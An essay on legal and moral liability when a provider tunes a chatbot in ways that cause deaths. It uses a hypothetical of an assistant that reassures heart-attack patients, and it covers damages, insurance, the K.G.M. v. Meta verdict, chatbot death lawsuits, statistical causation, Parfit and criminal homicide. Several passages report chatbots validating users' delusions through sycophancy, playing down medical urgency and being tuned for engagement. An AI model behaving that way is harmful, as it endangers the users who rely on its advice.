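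The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court found $2 million in punitive damages grossly excessive for a man who had won $4,000 in compensation because his new car had secretly been repainted. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what fines the law sets for similar behaviour. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it overturned a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. The Court wrote that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they exceeded a single-digit multiple of the compensation, and that where compensation is already large, the limit may be about equal to it. Its signs of reprehensible conduct included physical harm, indifference to safety, and malice or deceit rather than accident.

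At a ratio of nine to one, the family could get at most $18 million in punitive damages for its $2 million loss. A court that followed the one-to-one suggestion would allow $2 million. The family's lawyer will want to tell the jury about the other 799 deaths, but under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) jurors may consider harm to others only to judge how reprehensible the conduct was, not to punish the provider directly for that harm. If all 800 families sued and each won the highest amount, the deliberate provider would owe $14.4 billion in punitive damages and $1.6 billion in compensation, while the careless provider would owe $1.6 billion or less in total.

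### Insurance

A family that proves intent may have trouble collecting damages. Liability policies generally cover accidents, and California law forbids insurers to cover losses that the insured company caused wilfully. California also bars insurance for punitive damages, although some other states allow it. If a provider that caused harm deliberately has few assets, the family could win $20 million and receive less than a careless provider's insurer would have paid. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore often have a reason to claim negligence even when they suspect something worse.

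A recent dispute suggests that companies can lose some of their insurance cover even if nobody proves that they wanted to hurt people. Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, faces thousands of lawsuits alleging that it designed its platforms to be addictive and that young users developed depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports that more than 20 insurers asked a Delaware court to rule that they didn't have to pay for Meta's defence. Meta argued that the harm was accidental because it never intended any. The insurers replied that the lawsuits only had to allege that Meta deliberately designed the platforms as it did and that harm followed.

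Judge Sheldon Rennie agreed with the insurers. He wrote that the alleged conduct, even if seen as negligence, "describes deliberate acts rather than accidents". He applied California law, according to Insurance Law Alert's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026). His ruling covers only legal defense costs and leaves open whether the insurers must pay damages. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) reports that Meta asked the Delaware Supreme Court in June to review the ruling.

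On Rennie's reasoning, the knowing and reckless providers would probably have to pay for their own defence, because they deliberately rewarded return visits and the deaths followed from that choice. The careless provider has a better argument, since nobody there chose the fault. But if a family seeks punitive damages by arguing that the model's soothing manner was a deliberate design, that argument may give the insurers a reason not to pay.

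### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first jury to decide one of the social media cases found both negligence and malice. The plaintiff was Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian called K.G.M. in court papers. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram a few years later. She told the jury she was on social media "all day long" as a child, and that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She sued Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, over features such as endless feeds, videos that play automatically, and notifications. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled before the trial.

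In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury decided that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*, report that jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw. Her lawyers had based the case on the platforms' design because a federal law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

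The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. On the *Verdict Form*, jurors also found that Kaley had proved "malice, oppression, or fraud" against each company by clear and convincing evidence. They didn't have to specify which of the three. After another short hearing, they added $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports votes of 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages. A California civil verdict requires nine of twelve votes.

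The evidence of malice consisted largely of the companies' own documents. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes one from Meta: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. According to MLex, a legal news service, the jury also saw internal research in which Meta acknowledged that some adolescents were more likely to develop mental health problems from unhealthy use and named risks such as poor self-esteem and negative body image. Jurors also saw YouTube's goal of raising viewing to more than a billion hours a day by the end of 2016.

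None of those documents shows that anybody wanted Kaley to become depressed. Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company wasn't trying to harm users, and Google's lawyer pointed to parental controls and other safety tools. But Kaley's lawyers had to prove only conscious disregard, not a wish to harm. The companies they described resemble the reckless provider, or perhaps the knowing one. The case against a deliberate provider would have been much easier to make, but the jury would have given the same answer on the form.

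The punitive award was small for companies of this size. The judge told jurors that Meta's shareholders held about $217 billion in equity, so $2.1 million was about a thousandth of one per cent of that equity. Two jurors later told reporters that the panel had reached the $6 million total by estimating what an average person might earn and considering what Kaley had gone through and the work she could do. This method measures loss, so the award is weak evidence of how much punishment the jurors thought malice deserved.

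Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She ruled that Section 230 did not address the companies' design choices, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from an organisation that represented Kaley, quotes her as finding substantial evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of minors. She also found evidence that YouTube had put profits ahead of minors' safety. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, according to So's *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (2026).

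A second trial could have shown whether other jurors would also find malice. Two teenage plaintiffs were due to go to trial in Los Angeles on 28 October (Novak Jones, *Meta and Snap Face Major Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction*, 2026). One had already settled with Meta, and the other did so during jury selection (MyNewsLA, *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026). Snap then settled with both, which ended the trial before a jury heard the case (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

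### The chatbot death suits

Families have brought similar claims against AI companies, but so far these claims have led mostly to settlements and preliminary rulings. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her negligence and product liability claims to go ahead. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

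The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, accusing it of reckless indifference. That October, they amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct. They claim that OpenAI tried to keep users engaged by loosening ChatGPT's instructions about suicide in the year before Adam's death. Standing instructions like these are a form of tuning, so the claim is close to our thought experiment. But the family does not allege that OpenAI wanted Adam to die, so even if they proved everything, OpenAI would resemble the reckless or the knowing provider. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. That defence would be weaker if a jury found that the company had harmed him intentionally.

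In a later suit, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In mid-October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI within a week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse OpenAI of various illegal activities, and many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three further suits on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and presented them as negligence cases.

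A suit from later that month most closely resembles the case of the man with chest pain. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence. That allegation concerns what the model did, so they could win without showing that anyone at OpenAI foresaw her death.

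In November, families were in a San Francisco courtroom finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Most of them lead with negligence or defective design, which makes sense because these claims bring the same compensation as an intentional tort and are much easier to prove. Alleging deliberate conduct matters mainly for punitive damages and, probably, for the pressure it puts on a company to settle.

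### Should a provider pay without fault?

The choice between negligence and strict liability makes the most difference to what a careful provider has to pay in damages. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis for claims over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents. He argues that its flexibility suits systems that do so many kinds of work. Negligence also lets courts consider benefits to people other than the developer and its customers.

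The assistant that saves 5,000 users a year and kills 800 shows why those benefits matter. Under strict liability, its provider would owe $2 million for each death, or $1.6 billion a year, and would receive nothing for the 5,000 lives saved. The provider might then withdraw the model, which would lead to a net 4,200 more deaths a year. Under negligence, it would pay only if it could reasonably have avoided the deaths. This argument for negligence is weaker if users know about the benefit and pay for it, because the provider can then raise its price to cover the claims. It is stronger if the assistant is free, or if users do research with the model that helps everyone else.

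Supporters of strict liability have good replies. A careful provider that must pay for 800 deaths a year has a reason to invent new tests, whereas under negligence it can stop once it matches the best current practice. Strict liability also gives it a reason to consider whether to release the model to 100 million people at once, a decision that courts seldom examine in negligence cases. And families wouldn't need to reconstruct what happened inside a company during training. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Renee Henson, who has defended strict liability for catastrophic harms from AI by treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives.

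Ramakrishnan would borrow a rule from product liability to help families with proof. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the showroom, the driver can often sue without identifying the faulty part. He proposes a similar "malfunction doctrine" for negligence. It would apply when a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or crime, or clearly falls short of the safety that people may legitimately expect. The family could then put its case to a jury without further evidence that the provider was careless. A model that tells a man with a heart attack to wait until Monday might well qualify, whichever provider built it. The careful provider could still win by showing the jury its tests.

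The malfunction doctrine makes the provider's intent less important, since the family's claim starts from the model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan also wants courts to allow claims for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. Negligence law often gives no remedy for these injuries unless someone also suffers physical harm.

Ramakrishnan doesn't think better rules for lawsuits would be enough. Like Viscusi, he worries that the threat of paying damages discourages companies from looking for dangers, and society relies heavily on AI developers to find the dangers of their own models. Changing from negligence to strict liability wouldn't fully remove the problem, because a study that finds a product has caused deaths would still help the families prove their claims. He therefore sees an urgent need for regulation that applies before harm occurs, with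 government institutions or neutral outside experts making sure that developers properly investigate and reduce the risks.

### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, imposes liability without fault. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, even one delivered as a software update, can bring them under the new one. A provider that retunes an existing model could therefore become liable under the new rules.

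The wife and children would have to prove that they suffered a loss, that the model was defective, and that the defect caused the death. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The family wouldn't have to show that anyone at the provider was careless or wanted users to die, and proof of either wouldn't increase the award. The family could also bring a separate claim under national law based on the provider's fault, but most EU countries don't award punitive damages.

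Even so, the careful provider might not have to pay. The directive allows a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect while the product was under the maker's control. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, so it isn't enough to show that competitors would have missed the defect too. In our example, the provider meets this standard because no test known at the time would have caught the defect. But countries may exclude the defence in some circumstances, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. The careful provider could therefore owe $2 million in one EU country and nothing in another.

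A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. The German government approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, the family can't normally enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's judges would have to interpret the old national law in line with the new directive as far as the old law's wording allows, and the family might again have to argue about whether a language model is a product.

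## Who can be held responsible if no single death can be traced to the model?

We have assumed that the family of the man with chest pain can prove that a different answer would have saved him. If no family can prove this about its own relative, a provider could kill 800 people a year, even on purpose, and every family could lose in court.

A civil plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50%. If the only evidence is statistical, the probability comes from the relative risk (RR), which is the death rate among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who weren't. Our provider's users die at a rate of 800.8 per 100,000 instead of 800, so the relative risk is 1.001. Of the 800,800 users who die in a year, 800 would have survived the year without the tuning. For a dead user picked at random,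 the chance that the tuning killed them is

(RR − 1) / RR = 0.001 / 1.001 ≈ 0.1%.

The probability that the tuning caused a particular user's death exceeds 50% only if the relative risk is above 2, so the tuning would have to cause more than 800,000 extra deaths among users a year.

Some American courts won't let a jury decide causation from group statistics unless the relative risk exceeds 2, while others treat the figure as one piece of evidence among several, as Green, Freedman and Gordis explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (2011), a chapter in a manual for federal judges. The manual's latest edition, Kagan, Kaye and colleagues' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), revises or replaces every chapter, but the arithmetic behind the threshold hasn't changed.

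A strict threshold has odd results. If a tuning raised mortality by 99%, it would cause 792,000 extra deaths a year, and the provider would owe nothing. If it raised mortality by 101%, the provider could have to pay for all 1,608,000 deaths, though it caused only about half of them.

The 0.1% is also only a minimum. The philosopher Alex Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, points out that smoking can help to cause a cancer that the smoker would have developed anyway. The tuning might likewise bring forward deaths that would have happened soon. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* says that courts count an event as caused even if it would otherwise have happened later. Suppose the tuning makes about 41,600 users die a week early. This adds only 800 deaths to the first year's total, those that would otherwise have fallen in the first week of the next year. The chance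 that the tuning hastened a given death is then about 5%, still far below 50%.

Families usually know details of a death beyond the person's use of the model. Green and colleagues note that a plaintiff who can rule out other causes may succeed with a relative risk below 2. A saved conversation could help in the same way. Suppose that 1,500 users a year die within days of the model telling them that their chest pain can wait, and that 700 of them would have died anyway. The chance that the tuning killed any one of them is 800 in 1,500, or 53%, and the families might win. If the tuning still killed 800 but another 900 would have died anyway, the chance is 800 in 1,700, or 47%, and the families might lose. Someone also has to find the conversation, and relatives may not think to look for it. John Wihbey, a media professor quoted in Northeastern Global News's *Can an AI chatbot be held liable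 in cases of death?* (2026), says it is "not that easy" to prove how a technology harmed a particular person.

### Could anyone detect the 800 deaths?

Even if nothing about the users changed, the number who die would vary from year to year by chance. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that variation, is roughly the square root of the expected number of deaths. For 800,000 expected deaths, it is about 894, so the 800 excess deaths are smaller than the ordinary variation. A statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the rise in only about one year in seven.

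Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. If they observe users for a total of N years, the tuning causes 0.000008N extra deaths, and the standard deviation of the death count is √(0.008N). For 80% power at the 5% level, the extra deaths have to be about 2.8 times the standard deviation, which makes N about 980 million. All 100 million users would have to stay with the model for almost ten years, and about 7,800 people would die from the tuning in that time.

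This calculation assumes that the researchers know exactly how many users would have died without the tuning. In practice, a bad flu season or a change in who uses the model could shift mortality by far more than 0.1%. Comparing two randomly chosen halves of the users would avoid this problem, but deaths in both halves vary by chance, so the study would take even longer.

Counting only the relevant deaths helps more. Suppose 40,000 of the 800,000 deaths are from heart attacks, as are all 800 excess deaths. The excess is then a 2% rise in heart-attack deaths.

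| Deaths counted | Compared with | Time needed with 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | A perfectly known baseline | 9.8 years |
| All causes | A random half without the tuning | 39 years |
| Heart attacks | A perfectly known baseline | 6 months |
| Heart attacks | A random half without the tuning | 2 years |

Someone who already suspected heart attacks could therefore find the deaths fairly quickly if they could match users' accounts to death certificates. But only the provider can randomise its users, and Green and colleagues write that researchers can't knowingly expose people to something once they suspect it is harmful. So the provider's internal records may be better evidence than any count of deaths.

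The knowing provider's analysts made their forecast before release, when there were no deaths to count, so they must have multiplied several estimates together. For example, if 1 million users a year ask about urgent symptoms, the tuning causes an extra 8% of them to be told they can wait, half of those follow the advice, and the delay kills 2% of those who follow it, then 800 people die each year. If the delay kills only 1%, 400 die.

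### What studies of chatbots have measured

Published studies help with only part of that calculation, mainly how often chatbots give unsafe answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to four chatbots, mostly in late 2024. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot wrote each answer judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. Only one physician rated the answers to each question, and the models are now old.

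Draelos and colleagues also mention anecdotes. In one, ChatGPT delayed an elderly man's care by falsely reassuring him during a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. In another, it reportedly saved a man's life by sending him to the emergency department. We therefore can't even tell from unsafe answers whether chatbots raise or lower overall mortality.

Real conversations are better evidence of what people ask. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers and rated about one in five conversations as high-risk. One author read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found that in 56 of them ChatGPT either failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency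 of the problem. Playing down urgency is similar to the effect of our tuning.

The high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The study can't show why, and it has no record of what happened to the users afterwards. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that companies must monitor medicines for harm after approval, but that nothing comparable exists for chatbots' health advice.

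*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that people had sent to a support group about themselves or someone they knew. Raters found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide.

Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, or too eager to agree with users. The update was a form of tuning, so the timing suggests that tuning may have contributed to the harm. But the number of users was also growing, and everyone who wrote to the group already believed that a chatbot had done harm. Morrin and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused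 it. To estimate an effect on mortality, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without the chatbot, or with and without the update, and compare the number of deaths.

### Ways around the 50% rule

Some courts treat a lost chance of survival as an injury in itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed a claim against a doctor who had missed a patient's stomach cancer, although the patient would probably have died anyway. Medical Economics reports that the jury put the patient's chance of survival at 37.5% and awarded that share of the full $875,000 loss, or $328,125.

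Suppose the man with chest pain had a 40% chance of surviving if he went to hospital at once, and waiting cut it to 25%. His family would recover nothing under the ordinary rule. Under the loss-of-a-chance rule, they would receive 15% of their $2 million loss, or $300,000.

In principle, every user could make such a claim. An 8-in-a-million chance of a $2 million loss is worth $16, so 100 million users would receive $1.6 billion in total, the same amount the provider would owe for 800 proven deaths. But the Massachusetts court called the doctrine particularly appropriate to medical negligence and limited its ruling to that field, according to Claims Journal (2008). A family would have to persuade a court to treat the provider like a doctor, and living users would have an even harder case.

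Under proportional damages, the provider would instead pay each of the 800,800 bereaved families about 0.1% of its loss, or $1,998. The total would still be $1.6 billion, so the provider would have the right incentive to avoid the deaths. But nearly all the money would go to families whose relatives the model didn't kill, while the 800 families whose relatives it killed would each get $1,998 instead of $2 million. *Statistics in Toxic Tort Causation* cites a 1982 proposal of this kind by the law professor Richard Delgado. Judge Richard Posner later supported the idea, but as of 2011 courts had not adopted it in cases about toxic substances, Green and colleagues report. A court would also have to know that the relative risk was 1.001, which could take decades to establish from death counts alone.

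Neither approach makes the deliberate provider pay more compensation than the careless one. A court could add punitive damages. Under proportional damages, the most it could award would be $14.4 billion, the same as if all 800 families had proved their cases. But a family that sues the deliberate provider for a wrongful death must still prove that the model caused it.

Market-share liability solves a different problem, that of not knowing which company made a harmful product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), two women had developed cancers that they blamed on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. They couldn't identify the company that had made the pills, so the California Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages from each producer in proportion to its share of the market. One of the cancers linked to DES is so rare in young women who weren't exposed to the drug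 that doctors treat it as a sign of exposure. The families of our 800 know which company made the model, but because heart attacks have no such link to chatbots, they don't know whether it caused their relative's death.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies sell similar systems, and a victim may not know whose system caused the harm. She acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use the doctrine beyond DES. Under it, our deliberate provider would pay the same as a careless competitor with an equal market share. In *Magallanes v. Superior Court* (1985), a California appeal court refused to allow punitive damages in a market-share case.

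A public nuisance claim doesn't require tracing harm to individual victims. It covers unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, and governments usually bring it. Cities and counties in California used it against companies that had sold lead paint. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held the companies liable for promoting the paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. By that standard, the deliberate and knowing providers could be liable, but the careless one would not be. A court could make the liable providers pay to correct the harm, perhaps by retuning the model and warning users, but the 800 families would receive nothing.

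Other courts are more sceptical of public nuisance claims. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because, in its view, public nuisance law didn't cover making and selling lawful products. A court might also see 100 million conversations about health as private matters that don't involve a public right.

A regulator could hold the provider responsible most easily, because it needs less proof of causation. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote that a government agency may restrict a toxic substance even if the probability that it causes harm is very low, whereas a court in a tort case needs a probability above 50%. If the law required medical testing before release, a regulator could fine the careless provider for skipping it without showing that anyone had died.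 A fine of $16 per user would match the families' expected losses. Intent can raise a penalty; under California's unfair competition law, for example, courts can impose up to $2,500 per violation and must consider, among other things, how wilful the misconduct was. Criminal law can go further by punishing attempted murder, which requires no death.

### Who is wronged by a risk of 8 in a million?

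Suppose a perfect record of the year identified the 800 people the model had killed. That would settle who should receive compensation, but not whether the provider had also wronged the other 99,999,200 users.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry has argued that exposure to a risk isn't in itself a harm. If a drunk driver narrowly misses you, you are no worse off, though the driver behaved badly. Claire Finkelstein argued the opposite in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), on the grounds that people have an interest in not being exposed to danger, even if nothing happens to them. On her view, the provider has harmed every user it put at risk.

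The figure of 8 in a million is an average, and the risk varies widely between users. If 1 million of them ask about urgent symptoms during the year, all 800 deaths occur in that group, where the average risk is 1 in 1,250. The other 99 million turn out to have faced no danger from the tuning, although few of them could have known in January that they wouldn't need urgent advice. Even people who doubt that imposing a risk of 8 in a million wrongs anyone may feel differently about 1 in 1,250, especially when those at risk are the ones asking for help.

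Some philosophers think an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, but they disagree about when to judge this. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. The assistant that saves 5,000 users a year and kills 800 passes this test easily, because each user has a 50-in-a-million chance of being saved and an 8-in-a-million chance of being killed. Critics reply that 800 people will certainly die, and that "your prospects were good" is a poor answer to someone who is dying. Frick's view seems right for this assistant, because withdrawing it would leave more people with the same complaint.

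The knowing provider might also try to use Frick's argument, since people accept risks of this size for small conveniences and many users enjoy a soothing assistant. But users can't accept a risk they don't know about, and hardly anyone would choose to be soothed about a heart attack. The deliberate provider can't offer even this defence, because it added the risk to cause deaths.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

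The provider might still say that what it did to each user was too small to matter. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes the victim's pain noticeably worse, but by the end it is severe. The torturers then change their method. Each now presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse.

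Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" clearly act wrongly. His preferred explanation was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Another possible explanation is that each torturer is wrong to add even an imperceptible amount of pain.

Our provider has a weaker excuse than the torturers because it acts alone, and although each user's risk is small, the result is 800 deaths. Parfit also warned against ignoring small risks that affect many people or are taken many times. He pointed out that if engineers ignored every one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a reactor with many such weak points would soon suffer a disaster.

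The torturers are more like the people who help train the model. Suppose 1,000 contractors score sample answers for the deliberate provider. Together, their scores teach the model to tell people with chest pain to wait, but leaving out any one contractor's scores would make no noticeable difference. A contractor who knows this can't defend herself by saying that the model would have turned out the same without her. On Parfit's view, she acts wrongly by joining in.

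The philosopher Shelly Kagan would reach the same verdict for a different reason. He argues that in cases like this some contribution must make a difference, even if nobody can tell which. If the contractors' scores cause all 800 deaths, each contractor is responsible for 0.8 expected deaths on average, which is a great deal of harm to risk for a day's pay. But if their instructions mention only a friendly tone, and nothing in the sample answers would make a reasonable person suspicious, the managers who wrote the instructions are to blame, not the contractors.

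## When would the provider have committed a crime?

To convict the provider of killing the man with chest pain, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model caused his death. The 53% probability that might win his family's lawsuit is far too low. If the prosecutor can prove causation for all 800 deaths, whether the provider committed murder, a lesser crime or no crime depends on what its managers knew and wanted.

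### Homicide by state of mind

Under the Model Penal Code's definitions, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Homicide*, anyone who causes a death purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently commits criminal homicide. A purposeful or knowing killing is murder. A reckless killing is also murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life", and is otherwise manslaughter. A negligent killing is negligent homicide. The Code's maximum prison terms are life for murder, ten years for manslaughter and five for negligent homicide.

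The deliberate provider's managers have committed murder. Each user's choice to stay at home is no defence, because the managers planned to cause the deaths through that choice.

Read literally, the Code makes the knowing provider's managers murderers too, with the same maximum sentence. This raises the worry that every carmaker that can forecast deaths would be treated the same way. The law partly addresses this because a killing is criminal only if the killer acts "unjustifiably and inexcusably", according to the treatise chapter *§ 31.10 Criminal Homicide*. The Code also has a defence for people who cause harm to avoid a greater one. The provider whose assistant saves 5,000 users and kills 800 could try that defence, but a provider that only wanted more return visits could not.

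Not every state follows the Code on this point. In New York, a killer commits intentional murder only if their conscious objective was to cause death, so being certain that death will result isn't enough. A prosecutor there would have to prove "depraved indifference" instead. Under the jury instruction published by the New York Courts, this is the attitude of someone who "simply does not care" whether grievous harm results, and even a very grave risk of death doesn't establish it. The knowing managers would be glad if their analysts turned out to be wrong, and that may be enough concern to rule out a murder conviction in New York, though they would still be guilty of manslaughter.

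Manslaughter is also the natural charge against the reckless managers. A prosecutor seeking a murder conviction would stress that they accepted the danger was serious, exposed 100 million people to it, and refused to pay for a study. But the usual examples of extreme indifference are acts like firing a gun into an occupied house, which put a few people in immense danger. A jury might not see a slightly too reassuring chatbot the same way.

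The careless provider committed negligent homicide if skipping the medical questions was a gross departure from reasonable care, and no crime if it was an ordinary lapse. The careful provider committed no crime.

Companies sometimes plead guilty to homicide. In 2020 the California utility Pacific Gas & Electric admitted 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire its equipment started. It was fined about $3.5 million in total, including at most $10,000 per death for the manslaughter counts. At $10,000 per death, 800 deaths would cost our provider $8 million, or 8 cents per user.

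The Code's fines, which date from 1962, match culpability no better. A company pays up to $10,000 per offence, whether for murder or manslaughter, or double what it gained from the crime if that is more. If the return visits brought in $200 million, the knowing provider could owe $400 million, while a deliberate provider that killed out of hatred and gained nothing could owe $8 million. The Code does treat purpose more severely in one respect, because a court can dissolve a company if its board or senior managers purposely engaged in persistent crime and dissolution is necessary to prevent more.

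### Attempted murder without a proven death

The prosecutor probably couldn't prove that the model killed any particular user. A charge of attempted murder avoids this problem because it doesn't require a death. Someone who leaves a bomb in a crowded station has attempted murder even if the bomb is a dud and nobody can say whom it would have killed.

Under the Code's section on attempt (Open Casebook, *MPC 5.01 Criminal Attempt*), a person is guilty if they do something with the purpose of causing a death and needn't do anything more to cause it. Releasing the tuned model seems to meet this test. A defence lawyer could object that the provider still has to keep its servers running. But nobody has to make another decision for the plan to work, and each day the managers keep the model online to kill users is arguably a new attempt.

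It is harder to say whether the provider has committed a crime before release. A person who still has more to do is guilty only if they have taken a "substantial step" towards the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate their criminal purpose. The Code's examples include possessing materials specially designed for the crime and getting an innocent person to carry out part of it. A model trained to keep heart patients at home might count as specially designed material, and the contractors who scored its answers might count as innocent people. But a company could also reward answers that keep patients at home because it wanted to spare people needless trips to hospital. So the training run might not corroborate a plan to kill unless there was other evidence, such as a memo describing the plan, which would probably be enough.

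The managers have a defence if they completely and voluntarily change their minds and withdraw the model before it kills anyone. The defence doesn't apply if they withdraw it because an auditor has started asking questions.

Attempted murder under the Code carries at most ten years in prison, the same as reckless manslaughter. So when nobody can identify the victims, managers who meant to kill face the same maximum sentence as managers who recklessly killed people prosecutors can name.

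The knowing provider could also be guilty of attempted murder, because the Code requires either a purpose to cause death or a belief that the act will cause it. States can leave out the belief alternative. The equivalent part of New Jersey Courts' *Attempt*, a jury instruction, mentions only the purpose of causing the result.

The reckless managers neither wanted the deaths nor were sure they would happen, so they didn't attempt murder. A prosecutor could charge them with recklessly endangering other people, which doesn't require a death either, but the Code makes that a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison.

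| Provider | If prosecutors can prove the model killed someone | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Murder | Attempted murder |
| Knowing | Murder under the Code, possibly only manslaughter in New York | Attempted murder under the Code, but not in New Jersey |
| Reckless | Manslaughter, or murder if extremely indifferent | Reckless endangerment |
| Careless | Negligent homicide, if the lapse was gross | No crime |
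| Careful | No crime | No crime |

Intent therefore matters even more when nobody can trace the deaths. A provider that carelessly killed 8,000 users this way would have committed no offence in the table, but one that tuned its model to kill users could be guilty of attempted murder even if nobody died.

### Whose mind counts as the company's?

So far we have assumed that everyone who had a say in the release thought alike. If they didn't, a court needs a rule for deciding whose state of mind counts as the company's before it can convict the company, and not only the guilty individuals.

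American federal courts hold a company guilty if any employee commits a crime within the scope of their job and at least partly to benefit the company, a rule the Supreme Court approved in 1909. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to a local association. His managers had twice told him not to, and he said he had acted out of personal resentment. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction anyway.

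Most homicide cases fall under state law, and many states have narrower rules. Under the Model Penal Code, a company commits homicide only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, performed or recklessly tolerated the killing. A high managerial agent is an officer, or someone with enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy.

Some prosecutors have tried to prove a company's knowledge by adding up what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by cashing several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The judge told jurors that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, and the appeal court approved the instruction.

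Suppose three employees at our provider each know one part of the calculation that predicts 800 deaths. An analyst knows how many users ask about urgent symptoms, an engineer knows how many more of those users the tuned model will tell to wait, and a staff doctor knows how often such advice kills. Even if nobody has combined these figures, the company could still count as knowing about the deaths under the bank court's theory.

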